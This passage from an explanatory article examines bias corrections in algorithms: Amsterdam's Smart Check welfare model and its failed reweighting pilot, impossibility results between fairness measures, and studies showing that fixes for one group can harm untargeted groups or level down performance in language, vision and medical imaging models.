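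The base rates are consistent with this. Rates of 47% and 60% are far too high for ordinary applicants and look like those of the old investigations. If they do come from those investigations, the caseworkers' suspicions were right for 60% of the non-Dutch people they flagged and only 47% of the Dutch. A real difference in how often the two groups make errors could produce some of the same pattern, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is correct, Smart Check learned its bias against foreigners from the decisions of caseworkers who were biased against the Dutch.

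### Reweighting the old files

The team expected the city to cancel the project if the bias remained, so it turned to reweighting, which makes some files count for more than others in training. A file from group *a* with label *y* gets the weight

*w*(*a*, *y*) = *P*(*a*) × *P*(*y*) ÷ *P*(*a*, *y*).

Here *P*(*a*) is the group's share of all files, *P*(*y*) is the label's share, and *P*(*a*, *y*) is the share of files that have both. The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Combinations that are more common than expected therefore get a weight below 1, and those that are less common than expected get a weight above 1.

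Suppose an office has 1,000 old files, 600 from applicants with a Western nationality and 400 from applicants with a non-Western one. Investigators found an error in half of the Western files and three quarters of the non-Western ones.

| Group and label | Files | Weight | Files × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, no error | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
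| Non-Western, error | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, no error | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 1.6 | 160 |

After weighting, both groups have an error rate of 60%. The office needs to know each person's nationality to calculate the weights, but the model never receives it as an input.

The weights remove the predictive value of proxies. Suppose 20% of the Western applicants and 70% of the non-Western ones have more than one address on file, and the number of addresses is unrelated to errors within each group. In the unweighted files, 67.5% of people with more than one address have an error, compared with 55% of everyone else, so a model would learn to associate extra addresses with errors. In the weighted files, both figures are 60%, so it would not learn that association. An input that predicted errors within each group would keep most of its influence.

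Amsterdam did this with Western and non-Western nationality and did not try to correct for any other trait. In the files labelled worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse in the rest.

On the earlier applications, the fix gave the two groups almost the same false positive share, although men still fared worse than women. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

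However, the formula does not include false positives. The weights make each label equally common across the groups, and the city hoped that a model trained on the weighted files would also spread its mistakes evenly. The model did so on one set of applicants, but it might not on another.

### Why the gaps cannot all close

The gap in false positives shrank, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants with nothing wrong in their files, and it had already been higher for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones.

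Rearranging the formula for the false discovery rate shows how much each part contributes. As before, *p* is the base rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. A group's wrong flags come to *f*(1 − *p*) and its correct ones to *tp*, and their ratio is FDR ÷ (1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate. Therefore

*f* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × *t*.

Chouldechova published this relation in her work on COMPAS. It holds for any group and any model that catches at least one real case.

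In Amsterdam's first model, the base rate term was about 0.89 for Dutch applicants (0.47 ÷ 0.53) and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants (0.60 ÷ 0.40), which is 1.67 times as high. If the city had equalised both the false discovery rate and the true positive rate, only this term would have differed, and the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 1.67 times the Dutch rate. The actual ratio was 1.70. Non-Dutch applicants' higher true positive rate (59% against 44%) multiplied the ratio by a further 1.33, and their lower false discovery rate multiplied it by 0.76.

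Kleinberg and colleagues found the same conflict in scores rather than flags. They wanted a score of 0.6 to mean a 60% chance of the outcome in every group. They also wanted people who have the outcome to get the same average score in every group, and likewise for people who do not have it. They showed that a score can meet all these conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even coming close on every condition requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

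### What the theorem does not forbid

Narrowing one gap does not have to widen another, although Lighthouse Reports and the holiday-rental team at the City of Amsterdam have both written as if it must. Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had kept the first model but released one in four of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, chosen at random, without investigating them.

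| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch before the lottery | Non-Dutch after the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The lottery releases people with and without errors in the same proportion, so the false discovery rate stays where it was. Every other gap narrows, and the false positive shares, the city's target, end up almost equal. This would be a bad policy because it openly treats people differently by nationality and leaves unexamined a quarter of the errors the model had found among non-Dutch people. But it shows that the wider gap in false discovery rates came from the particular fix the city chose and was not mathematically unavoidable.

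Developers who start with a poor model often have better options than a lottery. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an Austrian model that sorted job seekers by their chance of finding work, and tested it on young people in Vienna. The rebuilt model misclassified about 30% of them, and its results for women and men differed on statistical parity, true positive rates and false positive rates. Most of the corrections they tried made the model fairer with little or no loss of performance.

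### Parents and other groups nobody checked

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants under Amsterdam's first model, and the city's fix, reweighting, widened the difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

The theorem concerns several measures for the same groups, so it doesn't apply to this harm, which fell on a different group, parents, on the same measure. Helping foreigners hurt parents in this model with these inputs. Lighthouse Reports describes both this harm and the conflict between measures as unavoidable trade-offs, but no theorem shows that the harm to parents was unavoidable. Experiments are needed to find out how often such harm occurs elsewhere.

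Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, discusses corrections that force a model to select equal numbers of men and women in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and that they need not match the reason for wanting equality. Reweighting could likewise close a gap in many ways, including by making the model rely more on inputs associated with having children.

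Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about something similar before the live trial. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background overall but still leave the model discriminating against women in that group. If the city fixed that, the problem might return for those women in certain postal codes. Such biases are harder to detect in smaller groups.

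### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on incoming applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The model did not meet its aims. Investigations went up instead of down, and those the model prompted were about as likely to find something as those caseworkers had started. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

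| Who screened the applications | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Men; nationalities about equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

By the end of the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. It is unknown whether it was more or less biased than they were. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application. The Algorithm Register suggests how both could be true. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation began,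 and income staff could still refer an application that the model had passed. But an officer who already knows that the model has flagged someone is not screening independently. The city could have kept a comparison by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers, or by having them record their own decisions before they saw the model's.

### Why the bias changed direction

Reweighting is an obvious possible cause, because it may have overcorrected. The weights reflected the difference between nationalities in the old investigations. If the difference among new applicants was smaller, the model would have made too large an allowance for foreign nationality, putting Dutch applicants at a disadvantage.

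Yet the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not reweighted for sex. This could partly be a side effect of the fix, since new weights change how a model uses all its inputs, but it is also a reason to look for other causes. Both the model and the applicants changed between the first test and the pilot, so comparing the two results cannot separate the effect of the fix from the effect of the new applicants.

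The threshold was almost certainly too low for the new applicants. The model had learned from files in which more than half the people had an error, so its scores were too high for ordinary applications. If 10% of applicants had an error and the model performed as the first model did for Dutch applicants, with a true positive rate of 44.4% and a false positive rate of 25.9%, it would flag 28% of applicants, and about 84% of those flagged would have no error. The pilot's flags were more accurate than that, and about as accurate as the caseworkers', but scores that were too high would still explain the rise in investigations. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

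The choice of threshold can affect bias as well as the number of applications flagged. Achterhold and colleagues cite a study of a Flemish model for job seekers in which the disparity between groups depended strongly on where officials set the threshold. However, lower base rates alone would not have turned the bias against Dutch applicants. At base rates of 47% and 60%, if the false positive shares are equal, the false positive rate is about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates had stayed the same while both base rates fell to 10%, the false positive share would also have become 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, the bias was against Dutch applicants instead, so either the model's error rates for the two groups must have changed or staff were judging its flags differently.

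A false positive in this project was a flag that city staff decided was unwarranted. In the earlier test, experts made that decision in a reinvestigation that had no consequences, while in the pilot, enforcement officers made it as part of their ordinary work. If officers were quicker to confirm a suspicion about a foreign man than about a Dutch woman, fewer of the wrong flags on foreign men would have been counted as false positives.

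Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women, which is 22% more. A gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women the same. With 160 and 195 wrong flags out of the same 800 each, the chance falls to about 3.5%. The city also checked several traits at once, which makes chance findings more likely. A ratio of 1.22 would have passed the test the city's data scientists set for holiday rentals, which allowed ratios up to 1.25.

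Officials also could not reproduce the original split between training and test files when they reran parts of their analysis for the journalists. Their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the broad findings were the same. Lighthouse Reports had to trust totals that it could not check against individual cases.

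The evidence does not single out one of these causes. The wrong threshold convincingly explains the extra investigations, but nobody has an equally good explanation for the reversal. The pilot does show that a correction that had closed a gap on one year's applications did not keep it closed on those from 2023, and that a city that had stopped at the first result would have reported a success.

### Back to the caseworkers

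Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

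Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Pulitzer Center he found this hard to accept, because going back to the old process was also a decision and that process had its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of benefit recipients, did not dispute that the caseworkers were biased. Her group had always said the existing system discriminated, and it had opposed the algorithm partly because it expected the algorithm to discriminate too.

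The model was tested for bias, corrected and tested again, and the city shut it down when it failed. The caseworkers were also tested for bias, but there was no correction or second test. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

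## When a fix for one group worsens the treatment of another

Amsterdam adjusted its welfare model for nationality, and full-time parents ended up worse off. This can happen to any group the designers leave out, because a model normally uses the same weights for everybody. If a fix changes the weight on months at the current address to help foreign nationals, for example, the scores of women and pensioners change too. Fixes that adjust only the output have a similar side effect, because the people they reclassify also belong to other groups, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity.

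### Closing the gap for women and doubling it for race

Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of four groups, and the bank's model approves more men than women. The bank closes the gap with reject option classification, which reverses decisions close to the threshold. It approves women who narrowly failed and rejects men who narrowly passed.

| | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
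| White men | 70 | 70 |
| Non-white men | 50 | 30 |
| White women | 50 | 70 |
| Non-white women | 30 | 30 |

Men and women now both have an approval rate of 50%, compared with 60% and 40% before. But the rate for white applicants has risen from 60% to 70% and the rate for non-white applicants has fallen from 40% to 30%, so the race gap has doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points.

The fix affected non-white men and white women because they were the ones near the threshold. Chen and colleagues use this example to explain that the method did so badly in their tests because people with one advantaged trait and one disadvantaged trait tend to get middling scores. If the bank had instead moved 20 approvals from white men to non-white women, every group would have had 50 approvals and both gaps would have closed. The harm to non-white applicants therefore came from the fix's rule for which decisions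 to reverse, and equalizing approvals between men and women did not require it.

### Equal on both traits, with nothing for foreign women

Checking both traits separately is not enough either. Suppose the housing office offers half of its 600 applicants free help with their forms.

| Offered help | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 100 of 250 (40%) | 100 of 150 (67%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
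| Foreign nationals | 100 of 150 (67%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

In this table, men and women receive help at the same rate, and so do citizens and foreign nationals, yet no foreign woman receives any. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, credit Kearns and colleagues with the general finding that fairness to separate groups does not guarantee fairness where the groups overlap. A training penalty on the gaps by gender and by citizenship would be zero here, so it would do nothing for foreign women.

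The usual remedy is to measure intersectional fairness, the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. Here that difference is 67 percentage points. But the number of subgroups grows quickly as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 subgroups, so an office with 1,000 files would average less than one file per subgroup.

### Eleven fixes on five datasets

Chen and colleagues measured how often fixes harm an untargeted group. They used five standard datasets, one each on income, reoffending and credit card default and two on health care use. Each dataset has two protected traits, either sex and race or sex and age. On each dataset they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and applied 11 fixes to one trait at a time. They then checked whether the gap on the other trait had grown, using three measures and averaging over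 20 random splits of the data. This gave 120 scenarios for each fix.

On average across the fixes, the gap on the untargeted trait grew in 57.5% of scenarios. With the worst fix, it grew in 88.3%. The table shows six of the 11 fixes. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the fixes targeted both traits together.

| Fix | Untargeted gap grew | Grew with a "large" effect | Subgroup gap shrank when the fix targeted both traits |
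|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE (adds artificial records) | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| META (changes the training objective) | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| MAAT (combines a fair model with an accurate one) | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| Equalised odds processing (adjusts the output) | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |

If a fix had no real effect on the second trait, random variation alone would widen that gap in roughly half the scenarios, so the average of 57.5% is less alarming than it looks. Results with a large effect, which made up 29.1% of scenarios on average, are better evidence. But "large" here describes how consistently the results differed between runs with and without the fix, so a gap that grew by one percentage point in nearly every run would qualify.

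The effect on the second trait depended far more on the choice of fix than the average suggests. Three methods caused most of the consistent damage. One of them, Fair-SMOTE, adds artificial records until the data are balanced on one trait, which can leave them more unbalanced on another. Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, rarely had a large effect on the second trait. Parents in Amsterdam were therefore somewhat unlucky, but these datasets differ too much from welfare files to estimate how unlucky.

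### When two traits go together

How much a fix for one group harms another should depend on how the traits that define the groups are related. If every woman who applied for a loan were non-white and every man white, closing the gap between the sexes would also close the race gap. If most of the women were white and most of the men non-white, shifting approvals from men to women would leave non-white applicants with fewer approvals.

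Chen and colleagues found some support for this. They coded each person as advantaged or disadvantaged on both traits and calculated how strongly the two advantages went together in each dataset. The stronger the link, the less often fixes worsened fairness on the untargeted trait, with a rank correlation of −0.64. In the credit card data, where advantaged sex and advantaged age coincided slightly less often than chance would predict, fixes worsened fairness on the other trait in 84.1% of scenarios when they targeted sex and 76.5% when they targeted age. In the COMPAS data, where advantaged sex and advantaged race coincided slightly more often than chance would predict, the figures were 40.9% when fixes targeted sex and 33.3% when they targeted race.

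The reasoning is sound for extreme cases, but the correlations between traits in these datasets range only from −0.07 to 0.10. The two health care datasets have almost identical correlations, yet fixes did harm in about 69% of scenarios in one and 50% in the other. So a developer could not use the correlation alone to predict whether a fix is safe.

### Taking gender out of an embedding

Language and image models usually have no separate input for sex. They turn a text or picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Arrows for things with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely they are associated, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones.

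A common fix, called projection, finds the directions that represent a concept such as gender and subtracts the part of the arrow that lies along them. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) showed in *Wring Out the Bias* why this can strengthen other biases. Suppose the arrow for "a photo of a boss" has length 1, with 0.6 of it along a gender direction and 0.2 along an unrelated race direction. Removing the gender part shortens the arrow to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The race part is still 0.2, but the arrow is shorter, so the association with race rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

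This side effect grows with the gender bias. With a component of 0.2 along the gender direction instead of 0.6, the association with race would rise by only about 2%. If the race and gender directions are not at right angles, the formula gains a second term, and the association can rise or fall.

Gender no longer contributes to the ranking of image search results, so race accounts for more of the remaining differences between the pictures' scores. The arrow's shorter length does not itself change the order of the results, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

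### Four fixes on ten language models

Chand and colleagues tested four fixes on language models: two forms of projection, a method that edits some of the model's weights, and a simple instruction to avoid stereotypes. They applied each fix to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They targeted race, gender, religion or profession with each fix and measured its effect on all four, for a total of 640 measurements.

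They used StereoSet, a test that gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations. One follows a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The coherence score is the percentage of cases in which the model finds at least one of the relevant continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The test combines them as

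overall score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50.

The fixes significantly improved the overall score on the targeted trait in only 20.6% of cases. They significantly worsened the overall score in 31.5% of the measurements on other traits. Targeting race, for instance, lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

The overall score can fall without any increase in stereotyping, so these figures do not show that stereotyping rose in 31.5% of cases. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an overall score of 72. If a fix reduces its coherence to 80, the overall score drops to 64 even though the model prefers stereotypes exactly as often as before. Failure to produce a clear gain even on the targeted trait was more common than the trade-off the study's title suggests, in which a fix makes a model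 fairer on one trait and less fair on another.

The results are slightly better on the stereotype score alone. Weight editing lowered it on the targeted trait in 72.5% of runs, the instruction in 45%, and the two kinds of projection in 42.5% and 35%. Some successful runs raised stereotyping on other traits. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, which the researchers attribute partly to its links with ethnicity and gender in the training text. They also mention a simpler reason, which is that the test has few items on religion. It has only 78, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

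### Training on gender and getting worse on appearance

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied a fix closer to the way developers now train commercial models. They used direct preference optimisation to reduce gender bias in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, training each model on pairs of better and worse answers from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias.

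Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. In one, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say which teacher is good. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

After the gender training, all three models gave more correct answers on every trait, including those the training had not covered. The average improvement was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. But separating the two kinds of question reveals a problem with physical appearance.

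| Correct answers about physical appearance | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

The models apparently became more likely to name someone, which helped when the text supported an answer but did harm when it didn't. They learned to avoid naming anyone in ambiguous cases involving gender, but not in those involving appearance. Llama also got significantly worse at ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability.

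Most of the side effects were good, however. Across nine untargeted traits (counting transgender identity separately) and three models, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose in 19 of the 27 combinations. It rose for race in all three models, by 11.6 points in Llama. The study also counts only right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether the wrong ones followed stereotypes. A model that names the fat person and the thin person equally often is guessing rather than showing prejudice, though guessing is still bad in a benefits office.

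### Prejudice that the training does not reach

Training can also reduce open bias against a group but leave a less visible kind in place. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that larger language models and those trained on human feedback expressed fewer open stereotypes about Black people, but their covert prejudice against speakers of African American English did not fall.

Later work suggests the same. Paraschou and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers want. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned version often failed to represent race in its early internal processing. That probably kept its safeguards from activating, so training meant to reduce bias may have increased the model's implicit bias. A second 2025 study found that models trained to give unbiased explicit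 answers still formed biased associations.

A housing office would therefore learn more from submitting the same application twice, once in fluent standard English and once with the grammar of a recent immigrant, and comparing the scores. Asking the model whether foreigners are dishonest is a poor test, because the answer will probably be no.

### Correcting several traits at once

One remedy is to target more than one trait at once, which often works on tabular data. When Chen and colleagues applied fixes to both traits together, MAAT reduced the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups in 98.3% of scenarios, and reweighting did so in 90%. Reject option classification did so in only 6.7%, so a method that increases unfairness on a second trait when applied to the first does not necessarily do better when applied to both.

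Correcting for a second trait reduced accuracy only slightly more, by an average of 2.4%, compared with 2.1% for one trait. But when an outcome is rare, a model can be accurate overall and still miss every case of it. In one of the health care datasets, about 17% of people are heavy users of care, so a model that never predicts heavy use is right about 83% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell by 1.7% with two traits and 0.8% with one. In 18.4% of cases, correcting for both traits widened the subgroup gap and worsened the model's performance.

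Another approach is to make the fix narrower. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposed correlation tuning, which changes only the column that records the protected trait. In the office with 1,000 old files, 300 of the 600 files from Western applicants are error-free, as are 100 of the 400 from non-Western applicants. Correlation tuning relabels 100 randomly chosen error-free Western files as non-Western. Each group then has 500 files, 200 of them error-free, so nationality no longer predicts an error. Since nothing else in the files changes, the relationship between errors and sex or age stays the same.

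Xiao and colleagues tested this on the same five sources of data. The simple version reduced the three measures of the gap by 57.4%, 54.6% and 40.6% on the targeted trait, and changed them by less than 1% on average on the untargeted trait. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, a newer method that also generates artificial records, increased the untargeted gaps by 37.5% to 110.5%. When applied to both traits, correlation tuning halved the difference in selection rates between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups.

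The averages may make the methods look better than they are, because increases in some scenarios can cancel decreases in others. FairMask's average effect on the untargeted trait, for example, was at most 3.5% in this study, but Chen and colleagues found that the method widened the untargeted gap in half of their scenarios.

Correlation tuning also works only if the model receives the protected trait as an input. Amsterdam left nationality out of its model, so relabelling nationality in the old files would have changed nothing. An office that is not allowed to give its model the protected trait cannot use correlation tuning, the fix with the smallest measured side effects. Reweighting does not have this problem, because it needs the trait only to calculate the weights.

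A second version of correlation tuning searches for the best number of files to relabel. It may relabel so many that the disadvantaged group looks better than the advantaged one in the training data, in order to offset proxies elsewhere in the files. If those proxies are weaker among new applicants, the method will overcorrect, as reweighting may have done in Amsterdam's pilot.

For embeddings, Gerych and colleagues replace projection with rotation. They remove the gender part of the arrow and add a new part of the same length that points equally towards "man" and "woman". The arrow for the boss keeps its length of 1, so its association with an unrelated race direction stays at 0.2. In tests with three image-text models on photographs of people and dogs, rotation reduced the targeted bias and changed the untargeted bias much less than projection did.

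The results are less clear on a practical task, identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities after the models were corrected for gender. Rotation raised accuracy for the worse-served gender from 72.8% to 80.6%, compared with 78.9% for projection. But the accuracy gap by skin tone grew from 5.3 points to 8.9 with rotation and to 6.4 with projection. On age and nose shape, rotation did less harm than projection. The geometry of rotation keeps associations with unrelated directions the same, but groups can still have unequal error rates when the model makes a decision.

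Broader training data may help too. Cheng (2025) reports in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* that training the image-and-text model LLaVA-7B on data covering several social concepts reduced its bias by 64%, compared with 30% for an earlier dataset. The two datasets may differ in other ways, so the number of concepts may not explain the whole gap.

### From stereotype scores to decisions

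Much of the evidence on language models comes from tests that do not involve a decision. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) points out that StereoSet and a similar test, CrowS-Pairs, measure the effect of a correction by the probabilities a model assigns to certain words or sentences. A caseworker never sees those probabilities. Studies of whether bias in a general model carries over into systems built on it have reached inconsistent conclusions, so a change in a StereoSet score is weak evidence of whether a benefits office will treat its applicants better or worse.

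Critics cited by Chand and colleagues found spelling and grammar problems in StereoSet, as well as items whose supposed stereotypes may be harmless. The test also reflects stereotypes held in English-speaking countries, and a Dutch welfare office might need to worry about different ones.

BBQ is somewhat closer to officials' work, since officials do ask which of two people is more likely to be at fault, often without enough information to tell. The tabular studies are closer still, because they measure who would get a loan or be classed as likely to reoffend. But they rely on the same few datasets, one of them from the 1994 US census, and nobody acted on the predictions. Amsterdam's parents remain the best example from a system that a public body meant to use, and even there the evidence of harm comes from a test on earlier applications.

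An office can get more relevant evidence from its own files by running the model before and after the correction on applications that differ only in a name, a nationality or the mention of a child, then comparing the results for every group large enough to measure. It has to look for gaps in both directions. Chand and colleagues counted any fall in the stereotype score as a success, even a fall from 50 to 40, which would mean the model had started to prefer the opposite of the stereotype. Gadhia found a similar drift toward women in OLMo 3.

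## When groups are made equal by serving them worse

The fixes in the loan example and in Amsterdam moved harm around, but some people gained. A fix can also close a gap without helping anyone. Suppose a screening model catches 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, and after a correction it catches 78% in both. If 1,000 people in each group have cancer, the model misses 300 of them before the correction and 440 after it. Of the 140 extra missed cancers, 20 are in group B, the group the developer wanted to help. If early detection saves one patient in four, 35 more people die.

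In ordinary levelling down, the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing, but here both groups lose. Reporting overall accuracy alongside the gap would reveal a loss, but readers might assume that group B had benefited from it.

### Why a penalty on the gap allows this

Many fixes add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, use this version:

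*L* + *α* × |*L*(A) − *L*(B)|.

Here *L* is the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. *L*(A) and *L*(B) are the average losses in each group, and *α* sets how much the gap between them counts. If the loss is higher in group B, raising *L*(A) shrinks the penalty just as much as lowering *L*(B) by the same amount.

Improving group B does lower the first term, *L*. But if the groups are the same size, each point added to *L*(A) adds only half a point to *L* and takes *α* points off the penalty. Once *α* is above one half, making group A worse lowers the total even if nothing changes for group B. With unequal groups, the threshold is group A's share of the data. Improving group B would lower the total faster but may be impossible with the available data, while making group A worse is always possible.

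The table treats the share of missed cancers as the loss and sets *α* to 2.

| Model | Missed in A | Missed in B | Average | Gap | Average + 2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 | 35 |
| Group B improves | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 5 | 22.5 |
| Both groups get worse | 22% | 22% | 22% | 0 | 22 |

The last model has the lowest total, so training would favour it over one that finds 50 more of group B's cancers and loses none of group A's. With *α* at 1, the better model would have the lower total, 17.5 against 22. A developer who keeps raising *α* until the gap disappears could therefore end up with the worse model, when a lower *α* would have favoured the better one.

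### Large networks that looked fair in training

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this pattern in networks that recognise attributes such as glasses in photographs of celebrities. On average across 13 attributes, all the existing fixes they tested lowered accuracy for both men and women, including the group the network already served worse.

Their explanation is that a large network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero for every group and there is almost no gap between groups for a penalty to reduce. The gap appears on new pictures, because the network generalises less well for one group. A fix that uses only the training pictures cannot measure that gap, but it can still shrink it by making the network worse. For example, a model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate for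 every group. Smaller models trained on tabular data make many mistakes in training, so their training gap is a better guide to the gap on new data.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested penalties on a network built to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The table gives the average gap in AUC between men and women. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it.

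| Training method | Training images | About 45,000 held-back images | 234 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Penalty on unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on unequal flagging rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The penalties changed the gap very little on the held-back set, so it is safer to say that they mostly did nothing useful. The researchers conclude from the last column that penalties can make a network less fair on new data, but that column rests on only 234 images, far fewer than the held-back set. The penalty on unequal losses was the exception. It narrowed the gap between the sexes on the test images, but differences between age groups grew for the condition where that gap narrowed most.

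Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. They trained a network to separate women's faces more sharply, because it had been less accurate for women. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on other photographs of the people in the training data. But on people the network had never seen, the fix lowered accuracy for both sexes, from 94.9% to 93.8% for men and from 90.7% to 85.7% for women, which widened the gap from 4.2 points to 8.1.

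### A fix that works in one hospital

The gap can also come back when a model is used in a new place. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, with and without fairness fixes, and tested them on images from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam.

In Boston, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several fixes closed that gap with little loss of AUC, even for the worst-served group, so levelling down is not inevitable in large networks. However, for some diagnoses the fairer models had lower precision, and their scores became less equally reliable across groups, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures.

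Yang and colleagues tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest at the new sites, using 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait. The relationship was negative in five combinations and weak in three more. A hospital that buys a corrected model may therefore lose precision without gaining fairness.

The team traced one such failure in a model that had no fairness fix. The model was trained in California to identify healthy X-rays, and there it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. No adjustment to the California results could have prevented this, because the gap did not exist there.

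Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was a poor way to pick one for other hospitals. Yang and colleagues did better by choosing, among sufficiently accurate models, the one whose internal representation of an X-ray carried the least information about the patient's group. They still recommend that hospitals monitor each group's results after they start using a model.

### Newer evidence: transfers and losses

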